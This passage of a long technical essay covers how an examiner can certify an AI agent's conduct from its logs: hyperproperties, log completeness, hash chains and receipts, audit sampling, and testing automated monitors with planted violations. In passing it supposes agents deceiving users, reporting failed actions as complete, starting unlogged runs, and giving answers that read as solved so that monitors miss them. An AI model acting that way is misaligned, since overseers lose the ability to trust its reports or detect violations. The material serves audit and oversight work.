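Under a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, each execution either complies or doesn't, regardless of the others. Some promises can't be checked one execution at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on a whole set of executions a hyperproperty. They give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all executions. Whether one slow execution is acceptable then depends on how fast the others were.

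A finite record can still show violations of some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if any violation can be proved from at most k executions seen together. Ordinary safety properties are the case where k is 1. For a rule that two executions with the same public inputs must look the same to an ordinary user, k is 2, since one mismatched pair proves a violation. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) likewise describes a requirement whose violation a monitor can detect only by watching the same system twice, because neither execution shows a violation on its own.

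Other hyperproperties require that some further execution be possible. For example, certain confidentiality rules require that, for any two executions, the system could also have produced a third that mixes them in a particular way. Six months of logs cannot refute such a rule, because a third execution that is missing from the log may not have happened yet. An operator should therefore write bounds about the executions that took place, and use an argument from the system's design to support claims about what it could have done.

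The distinction also matters to a customer who cares only about its own runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a safety hyperproperty holds for a set of executions, it holds for every subset. If none of the million runs contacted an unapproved system, none of the 4,000 runs for one customer did. But if the agent's average response time over those million runs was under a minute, the average for that customer could have been an hour.

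### Five bounds for the running example

The invented company promises only that its agent will stay within the approved list of systems. Suppose customers ask for four more bounds: a spending limit, no disclosure of personal data, equal treatment of similar customers, and no deception.

An AI system violates the bound *contact only approved systems* if it connects to a system that was not on the approved list at the time. One such connection in one run is enough to show a violation. The examiner needs the history of the list as well as the log of connections. If a customer removed a server from the list at 10:00 on 12 March, a connection to it at 09:59 was still permitted. Clarkson and Schneider's formal definition of access control likewise checks each operation against the rights in force just before it. The company must also decide whether an attempt that the filter blocked counts as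 a violation. With these points settled, two competent judges should agree on almost every log entry. They might still differ where several systems share one address, unless the list distinguishes them.

*Spend no more than £50,000 in total.* The agent breaks this bound with the first payment that takes the running total above the limit. This can happen without any single run looking suspicious, since a million runs cost £50,000 at 5 pence each and £60,000 at 6 pence each. The examiner has to add up all the runs and check the sum against facts outside the agent's log, such as invoices, bank statements and exchange rates. The wording also has to specify whether money counts as spent when the agent places an order or when the company pays, and whether refunds reduce the total. If they do, a refund in May can repair an overspend in March, and the limit applies only to the final balance on 30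 June. If they don't, the March overspend remains a violation. Once the company has fixed these rules, two judges do the same arithmetic, and if their answers differ, one of them can find the error.

*Disclose no personal data.* Taken literally, this bound would forbid the agent to send a colleague's phone number even to someone entitled to it. The company needs to define which data count, who may receive them, and what counts as disclosure. One run is often enough to show a violation, such as a passport number sent to a stranger. But the agent might also reveal a person's town in one run, their employer in another and their job title in a third, which identify the person only when combined. Clarkson and Schneider analyse a parallel case, in which a system splits a secret into shares and must never output all of them. When the number of shares has no upper limit, no fixed number of executions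 is always enough to prove a violation. An examiner therefore can't decide in advance how many of the agent's runs to read together. The outside facts are also harder to get, because they include the recipient's identity and permissions and perhaps what the recipient already knew. Two judges would agree about the passport number, but probably not about whether a job title and a small town identify someone.

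Showing a violation of the bound "treat like customers alike" takes at least two runs, in which customers who are alike in the relevant respects make the same request and get different results. The million runs form almost 500 billion pairs, but if the company has defined "alike" and "same request" exactly, the examiner can sort the runs into groups and look for any group with more than one outcome instead of comparing every pair. The examiner also needs outside facts about the customers, such as their contracts and locations, that may justify a difference. Judges can easily agree that one customer got a refund and another didn't, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether the customers were alike, or whether two differently worded answers amount to different treatment. If the definition of "alike" is so strict that every group contains only one run, the agent complies with the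 bound whatever it does.

To judge whether an agent broke the bound "do not deceive the user", an examiner would need to know what information the agent had, whether it made the statement in order to mislead, and what the user was likely to conclude. A false statement alone isn't enough, because it could be an honest mistake. A log of outputs and actions contains some of this information but may not establish the agent's purpose. Still, if the agent tells a user that it sent a file, and its log shows that the transfer failed and that the agent received the error message, two judges would agree at least that the report was false and that the agent had contrary information. They would agree less often about an accurate answer that leaves out an inconvenient fact. The company could therefore make the narrower promise that the agent never reports an action as complete when its log shows that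 the action failed or never took place. This covers honest errors as well as deception, so the examiner doesn't have to determine purpose, but it doesn't cover misleading answers on any other subject.

Before the period begins, the company can test how far judges agree by having two people independently apply a draft bound to the same old runs. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose the judges read 200 runs, both pass 190, both flag 4, and disagree about 6. They agree on 97 per cent of the runs, but on only 4 of the 10 that at least one judge flagged. The company should read the 6 disputed runs, find the words in the bound that caused the disagreement, and revise them.

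### Rewriting "acts responsibly"

"The agent acts responsibly" does not identify any event as a violation, so an examiner who certified it would be reporting a personal opinion of the agent. To make it checkable, the company can start with something irresponsible that its customers fear, such as losing files, and write a bound about that:

*The agent deletes no customer file unless a named employee of that customer approved the deletion of that file in the previous 24 hours.*

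A violation is now a deletion without a matching approval. It happens at an identifiable moment. Even if the company restores the file from a backup, the agent still deleted it without approval. The examiner needs the log of deletions, the log of approvals and a list of each customer's employees. Two judges who compare these records should reach the same answer.

The new bound loses much of the original meaning. If an employee approves the deletion of the wrong file, a responsible assistant would question the instruction, but the agent can delete the file at once and still comply. The bound also does not cover careless advice, neglected tasks or a rude message to a client. It is too strict in another respect, since the agent would break it by removing a temporary file that it had stored in a customer's folder a minute earlier. The company could exempt files that the agent created in the same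 run, but this would make the bound longer and give the examiner another fact to check.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a similar trade. A maximum response time for every execution could replace a limit on the mean over all executions. The maximum is an ordinary safety property and easier to check, but a system with a good average and a few slow responses would satisfy the original limit and violate the new one. An operator who replaces one bound with another should look for harmful events that the new bound permits and harmless events that it forbids.

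### Do checkable bounds miss what matters?

A critic could object that this method selects bounds because they are easy for an examiner to check. Of the five bounds, the two on which judges would agree most concern network addresses and money. Customers may care more about deception and unfair treatment, on which judges would agree least. An agent could stay within the approved list and the spending limit for six months while giving people bad advice every day. The certificate would be true, but a customer who read it as a general endorsement would be worse informed than one who had never seen it. The operator might also focus on the bounds an examiner checks and neglect everything else.

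Bounds whose violation can be recognised do leave out what the objection describes, but a vaguer bound would not fix the omission. If two competent examiners could read the same runs and disagree about whether the agent had acted responsibly, the certificate would reflect the examiner's judgement more than the agent's conduct. The customer also could not later show that the certificate was false, because no event would clearly count as a violation.

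Narrow bounds can also protect against broad harms when they cover a step that the harm requires. An agent that steals data has to send it somewhere, and one that wastes a customer's money has to spend it. A limit on destinations or payments therefore rules out many harmful actions, including some that nobody foresaw when writing the bound. It offers little protection against harm that needs no unusual step, such as bad advice given to the right customer through an approved channel.

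For harms of that kind, the company could ask the examiner for a separate assessment. Several reviewers would read a sample of the agent's answers, judge whether each was misleading, and report how often they disagreed. The result would be an informed opinion about the sample, which a customer may well find more useful than the certificate on network connections. The assessment should not use the certificate's wording, because a reviewer's opinion that the answers were honest does not establish that no deception occurred.

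## Showing that the record of the period is complete

An examiner who finds no violations in the log needs evidence that the log is complete before relying on that result. The examiner has to start from something outside the log, because even a careful search can't find a run that is missing from it.

### Existence and completeness

Auditors distinguish two claims about a company's accounts. In PCAOB's *AS 1105*, existence or occurrence means that the recorded assets are real and the recorded transactions took place. Completeness means that the accounts include every transaction they should. For an AI agent's log, existence means that every recorded run happened, and completeness means that no run is missing.

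The tests for these claims run in opposite directions. To test existence, an examiner picks an entry in the log and looks for outside evidence of it, such as the file the agent supposedly sent. To test completeness, the examiner picks a piece of outside evidence and looks for the entry. PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company never recorded, the auditor can take shipping documents and look for the matching sales. To find unrecorded purchases, the auditor can take later payments and check whether the debts had been recorded.

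An operator has little to gain from inventing runs, but a missing run could hide a violation, so checking that the log is complete matters more than checking that the logged runs took place. An examiner can't establish completeness by sampling log entries, even if outside evidence confirms all 10,000 in the sample, because a missing run has no entry to sample.

### Independent sources for an AI agent

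At least five kinds of outside evidence can reveal a gap in an agent's log.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bills | Machines that ran while the log shows no activity | A few extra runs on machines that were already on |
| The model supplier's usage counts | Calls to the model with no matching run | Runs on another supplier's model or on the operator's own hardware |
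| Network traffic | Connections from the agent's servers that the log omits | What an approved server did with a command afterwards |
| Use of credentials | Sign-ins with the agent's accounts when no run was active | Actions that needed no sign-in |
| Records of the systems acted upon | Files, payments and commands that arrived from the agent | Systems whose owners the examiner doesn't know to ask |

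The last source is weak for the bound in the running example because the examiner can ask the owners of approved servers for their records, but a forbidden server could be anywhere. Network traffic is more useful, as long as all of it passes through a point where it is recorded. The examiner can use both sign-in records and network data to find a second model supplier that the operator forgot to mention, as Hillier proposes for checking a company's inventory of AI systems.

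PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable outside source generally more reliable than evidence only from the company. A supplier's bill loses some of this advantage if it reaches the examiner through the operator. When a company passes on outside information in electronic form, PCAOB expects the auditor to find out how the company received and processed it, and to test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over it work. The examiner can avoid some of this work by asking the supplier directly. Auditors call this confirmation, and PCAOB's *AS 2310* lists completeness among its uses, for example to check that a company has recorded all its debts. A model supplier is a good source because it loses money if it undercounts usage.

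### The missing 4,200 runs

The invented company's log contains 1,000,000 runs from January to June. Its model supplier, which charges by the run, billed it for 1,004,200 runs. The difference of 4,200 runs is 0.42 per cent of the bill, or about 23 runs a day. If a supplier charged by the amount of text processed instead, the examiner would have to match individual requests to the model.

The examiner should match individual runs and not just compare totals, because the difference between totals can conceal a larger gap. If 1,800 logged runs failed before they reached the model, the supplier never charged for them, and 6,000 billed runs have no log entry. Suppose, though, that every logged run does appear on the bill, so exactly 4,200 are missing from the log. They could be any of the following:

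- **Runs outside the period.** The bill may include a few hours of 31 December or 1 July. These runs should appear in the log for those days.
- **Repeated requests.** The company's software may have given up waiting for an answer and sent the task again, so the supplier billed two runs and the company logged one. Each should have a near-identical neighbour on the bill, seconds or minutes away.
- **Tests.** Engineers may have used the live account for experiments. These runs should come from a test machine.
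- **A logging failure.** The agent may have worked for customers while a server wasn't writing its log. These runs should cluster by server and time. At the company's usual rate, 4,200 runs would be about 18 hours of the whole service.
- **Use outside the normal software.** Someone may have stolen the company's access key, or the agent may have started runs by itself. Unfamiliar addresses or odd hours would point to this.
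- **A billing error.** The supplier can check its own records.

Suppose the examiner sorts the 4,200 by time, server and access key, and identifies 2,900 repeated requests and 600 tests. The remaining 700 came from one of the company's ten servers during 30 hours on 9 and 10 May, when that server's disk was full.

The 2,900 repeated requests should be checked for missing actions. If the first answer never reached the company's software, the agent could not have acted on it. But if the answer arrived and the agent acted on it before the software crashed, the action may not have been logged. Software that writes an entry only when a run ends tends to lose the entries for runs that went wrong. A better design writes one entry before each action and another after it, so that if the software crashes in between, the examiner can see a first entry without a second.

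For the 700 runs in May, the examiner can look for a substitute for the log. Under a PCAOB rule, an auditor who can't examine some items, for example because documents are missing, may leave them if counting them all as errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Otherwise the auditor should consider other procedures, and should also ask what the missing documents imply about fraud or the integrity of management. In a set of accounts, 700 items in a million might not matter, but when a single event breaks the bound, counting even one missing run as a violation changes the conclusion, so the examiner can't dismiss any of the 700.

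If a separate firewall recorded the server's connections during those 30 hours, the examiner can compare them with the approved list. This could support a finding that the agent connected only to approved addresses, even though the records of its runs are lost. It would not support a finding that the agent stayed within a bound on disclosing personal data, because a list of addresses doesn't show what the agent sent.

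If no substitute exists for the missing logs, the certificate has to cover less. The examiner could write: "This certificate covers the 1,000,000 runs in the operator's log. It does not cover the 700 further runs that the supplier billed on 9 and 10 May, for which no log exists." If the examiner could not explain any of the 4,200 unlogged runs, the exclusion could not name a server or a date. The certificate could then make a claim only about the logged runs, not about the agent's behaviour over the six months. The company logged 99.6 per cent of runs, but this should give a relying party little reassurance, because whatever caused a violation may also have stopped the logging.

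Even if every run appears in the log, some actions within a run may be missing. The log may have only 29 of a run's 30 actions, for example, so the examiner should also compare the firewall's list of connections with the connections in the log.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Reconciliation may not reveal that the operator edited an entry. If, in July, the operator changed a forbidden address in a May entry to a permitted one, the log would still contain 1,000,000 runs. Tamper-evident logging uses hashes, or digital fingerprints, to reveal such changes. Nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

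In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Entry *eₙ* has the hash *hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)*, where ‖ means joining the two strings. If someone edits entry 400,000 in a log of a million entries, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An examiner who holds the original final hash can detect the edit by recomputing the chain, but this takes a million steps.

A Merkle tree makes the check faster. The log's keeper hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. Eight entries take three rounds of pairing, and a million take 20.

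An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry belongs to the tree with a given root. To prove that the eighth of eight entries is included, the keeper supplies the hash of the seventh entry, the hash covering the fifth and sixth, and the hash covering the first four. The examiner combines these with the eighth entry and checks that the result is the root. For a million entries, the proof needs at most 20 hashes, and the examiner doesn't have to see any other customer's data.

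A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the examiner holds the root *R₄* from when the log had four entries, and the keeper now presents *R₈* for eight entries. The keeper supplies *k*, the hash covering the four new entries, and the examiner checks that *R₈ = H(R₄ ‖ k)*. If the keeper had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the equation would fail. Trees of other sizes need a few more hashes.

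These proofs help only if the examiner holds a root that the operator can't replace. An operator that controls the whole log could edit an entry, recompute every hash and present the new root as the original. To prevent this, the operator sends each root to an outside party, who records when it arrived. An operator that sends a root only on 30 June has six months to edit entries unnoticed. If it sends one every day, it has at most about a day, and the examiner can check that each of the 181 roots is consistent with the one before.

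### Signed statements and action receipts

The IETF published a general design for such outside parties in June 2026. In *RFC 9943*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call the outside party a transparency service and compare its work to a notary's. An issuer signs a statement and submits it. The service checks the signature and any other conditions in its registration policy, adds the statement to an append-only log, and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the log includes the statement, and anyone with the service's public key can check it without contacting the service. The design also requires that everyone with access see the same sequence of statements. A service that showed different logs to different people would risk issuing contradictory receipts.

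The document is about software supply chains, where a statement might be a list of components or the result of a security scan. An operator could use the same format for an agent's log entries or for daily roots. Birkholz and colleagues note that a registered statement may be false, because registration proves only that the issuer produced it. They also note that an issuer can submit some statements and withhold others, and that the log's order may differ from the order in which the issuer signed the statements, unless the service's policy guarantees otherwise. The order matters for a bound such as "sends nothing after reading a payroll file".

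To guard against withholding, Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to accept a signed statement only if they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. An operator could apply this rule to actions by having every approved server refuse commands that come without a receipt. Every command those servers accepted would then have an entry in the log. But whoever runs a server outside the approved list has no reason to require receipts, so this arrangement would miss the connections that the bound forbids.

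Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose receipts designed for agents' actions. Their system, AgentBound, stands between the agent and the systems it acts on. It checks each proposed action against the agent's delegated permissions, the owner's signed policy and the target site's own rules, and applies the strictest result. In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's policy requires review, so a person must approve the launch.

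When AgentBound finishes evaluating an action, and before the action takes place, it creates a receipt containing the action, the versions of the rules, each judgement and the result. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound countersigns both the receipt and the agent's signature. An examiner can later fetch the same versions of the rules and repeat the decision. Because the receipt is created before the action, a result of "permit" is better evidence that the action was approved than that it happened. To confirm that it happened, the examiner would want the target system's record.

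Kaul and colleagues report no experimental results yet. They define a benchmark that includes the escape rate, the share of rule-breaking actions that get past the system and take effect, but they give no value for it. Their design assumes that the signing keys stay secret, that the receipts reach an append-only store, and that AgentBound evaluates every consequential action before it happens. They acknowledge that the design does not cover an agent that can reach outside systems directly.

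An examiner most needs to test this last assumption. Hashes, signatures and receipts can prove that nobody altered or removed an entry after the operator committed it to the log, but not that every action produced an entry. In the running example, the server with the full disk could have a valid hash chain up to 9 May and another from 10 May, and every inclusion and consistency proof would succeed.

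Withholding credentials from the agent gives better protection against unlogged actions. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a prototype in which the agent has no authority to carry out designated high-risk actions. The agent collects signed evidence that the conditions for an action hold, and a separate hub checks the evidence, records its decision, and either performs the action or issues a narrow permission. If the agent has no other way to perform the action, it can't do so without leaving an entry in the record. But the hub covers only the actions that the organisation designated, so an action it overlooked may leave no entry.

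### Which model ran, and on which machines

A forbidden connection breaks the bound no matter which model made it, so the truth of the behaviour claim doesn't depend on the model's identity. The identity matters if the certificate names a model version, or if a bank wants to know whether the agent it will use in July is the same one that worked from January to June.

The version number in the log is only a label that the operator's software wrote, but an examiner can compare it with the supplier's change announcements and the operator's deployment records. In Hillier's draft, the issuer compares recorded versions with the systems in operation and looks for changes during the period. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a model's statistical signature to check from outside whether the deployed model is the audited one. This test covers only the moments when the examiner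 samples the service, and it could miss a different model that serves some customers or runs at certain hours. The record also needs to include the model's instructions, filters and tools, because a change to any of them can alter its behaviour.

Hardware attestation gives direct evidence of what a machine loaded. The machine computes hashes of its software as it starts, and a secure chip signs them. The examiner verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the hashes cover the model file, a match shows that this machine loaded that model, but not whether the operator also used a second machine that it didn't mention.

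An examiner can look for undisclosed work through compute accounting, which means tracking computing power to verify that the company used it as described. This method detects large hidden jobs better than small ones. Suppose the invented company ran its own model on ten rented processors for 181 days, or 43,440 processor-hours. If each run takes 2.4 minutes, the million logged runs account for 40,000 hours and leave 3,440. Those hours might all be idle time, but they are also enough for 86,000 unlogged runs. The missing 4,200 runs would have needed only 168 hours, which the examiner could not distinguish from idle time. Brundage and colleagues give an example in which accounting rules out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but not every small job.

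None of these methods is routine yet. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that audits using statistical signatures could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting companies' secrets and standardising methods. They estimated early 2027 at the soonest for audits with detailed compute accounting, and late 2027 for audits that rely on hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs across a company's infrastructure. They called both dates uncertain and dependent on significant early investment. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a way to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, using secure areas on Nvidia H100 processors, but only on small systems that were not in production. For a certificate covering the first half of 2026, an examiner would therefore rely mostly on ordinary deployment records and the supplier's confirmation.

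### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 will require providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 will require the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

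These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, postponed the part of the Act that contains all three articles. The duties will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028. An ordinary office agent isn't automatically high-risk, but it could be if a customer used it to screen job applicants.

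Six months is also too short for the certificate in the running example. If the company deleted each entry after exactly six months, the entries from 1 January to mid-February, about the first six weeks of the period, would be gone by the time the examiner signs on 15 August. The contract with the examiner should therefore require the company to keep the whole record until the certificate is no longer open to challenge. Complying with Article 12 would not show that the record is complete either, because the article only requires the system to be able to record certain kinds of event, which doesn't guarantee an entry for every action.

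### Privacy and confidentiality

A full record of an office agent's work contains customers' documents, employees' messages and perhaps passwords. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation when the AI amendments passed. Operators therefore have to plan their logs under the existing rules.

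The conflict is more serious for some bounds than for others. To check connections against the approved list, the examiner needs only the run number, time, destination and version of the list, and the company can keep these for longer than the documents the agent read. To check that the agent disclosed no personal data, the examiner needs the content it sent, which is the most sensitive part of the record.

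Sending only hashes to an outside service keeps the content private. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or sensitive to share, though they note that an observer could still learn something from the order of entries. If the data is short or predictable, such as a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible value until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

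A hash remains after the company deletes an entry's content, so it still proves that the entry existed, but the examiner can no longer read the entry. The company can avoid this problem by having the examiner review the record every month, before the deletion date, and note the result beside the hash. When the company has to delete something earlier, for example at a person's request, it should leave a dated marker so that the examiner can tell a lawful deletion from a missing entry.

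Giving the examiner access creates a further risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also suggest using AI tools to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A summary could omit the one forbidden connection in a run, so the examiner would first have to test the tool on runs with known violations. If a customer refuses to let anyone outside the company read its 4,000 runs, the certificate has to state that it excludes those 4,000 runs, as it does for the 700 runs from May.

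## Examining the record by sample and by automated monitor

After establishing which runs the record contains, an examiner has to check them for violations. In the running example, reading all 1,000,000 runs at five minutes each would take one person about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work. The examiner can instead read a random sample, screen every run with a monitor, or combine the two.

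Some bounds can be checked without sampling or a monitor's judgement. A short program can check that the agent opened no connection to an address outside the approved list by comparing every logged destination with the list in force at the time. Checking the company's broader promise, that no action reaches a system outside the list, takes judgement. Even with the approved servers' own logs, someone has to work out whether a connection from one of those servers came from the agent's command or from another program on the same machine.

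### How many items auditors test

In audit sampling, an auditor tests some items and draws a conclusion about all of them. To test a control, the auditor counts deviations, or cases where the control did not work as prescribed. If the invented company requires its staff to review each blocked connection within 24 hours, a late or missing review is a deviation.

The sample size depends mainly on the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB considers 5 per cent or less reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10 per cent or more when other tests support the same conclusion. The auditor must also accept some risk that the control is worse than the sample suggests. The PCAOB mentions 5 to 10 per cent, which corresponds to 90 to 95 per cent confidence. An auditor who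 expects a few deviations needs a larger sample than one who expects none.

In PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate of deviations is 5 per cent and the auditor tests a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5 per cent is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high.

A sample of 60 is enough because a control that fails 5 per cent of the time would produce 60 clean items with a probability of only 4.6 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of all items are deviations, a randomly chosen item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such items are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest sufficient sample when it contains no deviations.

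| Tolerable rate | Items needed at 90 per cent confidence | Items needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 22 | 29 |
| 5 per cent | 45 | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The total number of items hardly matters unless it is very small, as the PCAOB also notes. A clean sample of 60 supports the same conclusion about the rate whether it is drawn from 10,000 blocked connections that the staff reviewed or from a million.

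### What a clean sample of runs leaves possible

The same calculation applies when the examiner samples runs and looks for violations. To find the highest violation rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 60 clean runs, the limit *p* is 4.9 per cent, so up to about 48,700 runs in a record of 1,000,000 could contain a violation. Reading 3,000 clean runs takes about 250 hours and lowers the limit to 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 runs. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

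Auditors can work with limits like these because a failed control often does no damage. PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was properly authorised but lacks evidence of approval. Auditors also rely on evidence other than the sample. In PCAOB's model, the overall risk is the product of inherent risk, control risk and two detection risks, one for the sample and one for the auditor's other procedures. Suppose an auditor will accept an overall risk of 5 per cent, assumes an error will arise, and estimates that the controls would miss 50 per cent of such errors and the other procedures would miss 30 per cent. The auditor can then accept a 33 per cent chance that the sample misses the error, because 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33.

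This model assumes that auditors almost always recognise an error in the items they examine. The PCAOB acknowledges that an auditor could examine every item and still miss an error, but expects good planning and supervision to make this risk negligible. Nobody has shown that the risk is negligible for automated monitors of AI agents.

The behaviour claim has no tolerable rate of violations, because a single one makes it false. If exactly one run contains a violation, the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of runs in the sample. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the examiner has to read 950,000 of the million runs. If *k* runs contain violations and the examiner reads a share *f* of all runs, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

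| Runs with a violation, out of 1,000,000 | Runs to read for a 95 per cent chance of finding one | Time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 79,000 hours |
| 10 | 259,000 | 21,600 hours |
| 100 | 29,500 | 2,460 hours |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |

Sampling suits faults that recur, such as a setting that makes the agent mishandle one run in a hundred. It also suits claims about controls, because a control that works 97 per cent of the time may be good enough. But sampling can't certify that there were no violations. The PCAOB similarly says of accounts that if the circumstances don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything.

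### Choosing runs by date and by risk

Faults often cluster in time. Suppose the filter was off for nine days in March, and that any run from those days shows this. Nine days are 5 per cent of the 181-day period, so a random sample of 60 runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one run from them. If the filter was off for only one day, the chance falls to 28 per cent. An examiner who takes one run from each day is certain to include a run from that day. The PCAOB encourages this kind of grouping and advises choosing a method that can select items from the entire period.

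An examiner can also read the runs most likely to contain a violation. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. In the example, perhaps 20,000 runs sent commands to servers that can pass them on to other machines. If the examiner believes a violation would have an 80 per cent chance of being in this group, reading the whole group gives the same chance of including it. A random sample would need 800,000 runs to do as well.

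This is only a partial remedy, because the 80 per cent is the examiner's opinion and nothing in the 20,000 runs can confirm it. If the examiner has misunderstood how the agent works, the violation may be elsewhere. A clean result in the high-risk group also doesn't give a violation rate for the other 980,000 runs. For that, the examiner needs a random sample of those runs, and should keep the two results separate.

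### What a clean result from a monitor is worth

A monitor can screen all 1,000,000 runs, but it may miss a violation. Suppose the examiner initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of exactly one violation in the period and an 80 per cent chance of none. A monitor with 90 per cent recall screens every run, and reviewers find that all its alerts were false alarms.

The examiner would get this result if there was no violation (80 per cent), or if there was one and the monitor missed it (10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent). The probability of a violation is therefore 2 ÷ 82, or about 2.4 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the monitor's result.

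Now suppose that 30 per cent of possible violations are of a kind the monitor can't recognise, perhaps because nobody described them in its instructions. The monitor still catches 90 per cent of the rest, so its overall recall is 63 per cent. The probability of a missed violation is 37 per cent of 20 per cent, or 7.4 per cent, and the final probability is 7.4 ÷ 87.4, or 8.5 per cent. The screening results would look the same in both cases. They would also look the same if the initial probability were 50 per cent, but the final probabilities would then be 9 and 27 per cent. The examiner has to judge the initial probability from other evidence, such as the agent's history and the controls around it.

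A monitor is more likely to catch at least one of several violations than a single violation only if it might miss some and flag others. If the agent sent the same kind of command in ten runs, a monitor that cannot interpret that kind of command will miss all ten violations.

The false alarm rate determines how much review time the monitor requires. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million runs produce about 1,000 false alerts, which one person could review in about a month at ten minutes each. At 5 per cent, there would be 50,000, which would take more than four years. The examiner can usually make the monitor more sensitive, but this raises the number of false alarms as well as recall, so the time available for review limits the recall the examiner can achieve.

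Reviewers make mistakes too. If they dismiss one in ten of the real violations flagged by a monitor with 90 per cent recall, the whole process catches only 81 per cent of violations. A reviewer who has dismissed 600 false alerts in a row may read the next one less carefully. The examiner can test for this by mixing a few known violations into the alerts without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

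### Measuring recall with planted violations

The examiner learns the false alarm rate by running the monitor and reviewing its alerts. Recall is harder to measure, because a missed violation produces no alert. To measure it, the examiner usually copies real runs from the period, edits each copy to contain a known violation, mixes the copies with ordinary runs, and counts how many of the edited copies the monitor flags.

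If the monitor catches 100 of 100 planted violations, its recall is at least 97 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.05^(1/100) is 0.970. To raise that lower limit to 99 per cent, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. If it misses 5 of the 100, the lower limit falls to about 90 per cent.

These limits hold only for violations like the planted ones. The calculation treats the planted cases as a random selection from all the violations that might occur, but the examiner can plant only what someone has thought of. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much the selection matters. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk where an agent handles refunds, and made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step in a correct run. In 50 of them, the change added an invented promise to the agent's reply, using one of four sentences. A language model told to check each step flagged one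 sentence all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. An examiner who had planted only the sentence that was always flagged would have measured perfect recall for invented promises.

Mohammadi also had a real agent work through 60 tasks at the support desk. A rule-based check found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 runs. The monitor flagged only 6 of these (46 per cent), whereas the same kind of monitor had caught 44 of 50 planted cases of stopping too early (88 per cent). In the 7 missed runs, the agent looked up the order and gave an answer that read as if it had solved the problem. This never happened in the planted cases. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is a good reason to distrust a recall figure based only on planted cases.

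A monitor can also achieve high recall by flagging almost everything. One small model flagged 397 of Mohammadi's 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. The remedy is to test the monitor on both the faulty runs and the correct runs they came from, and to subtract the rate at which it flags the correct runs from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones. When Mohammadi gave a larger model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 34 to 76 per cent of faults, depending on their type, even where the fault had left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct versions exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

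To plan the work, the examiner also needs an early estimate of the false alarm rate, which should come from ordinary runs. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on an agent's stored memory. The first estimate of its false alarm rate came from sessions in which a defence had stopped an attack on the agent. In a follow-up on 4,160 ordinary sessions, the detector raised false alarms in 41 per cent, because it in effect flagged any session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending a message.

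A small test can also miss a false-alarm rate that matters over many runs. Mohammadi's step-checking monitor raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but his 95 per cent interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6 per cent. At that rate, a million correct runs would produce 36,000 false alerts. An examiner needs about 3,000 ordinary runs without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent.

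### How well language models detect violations

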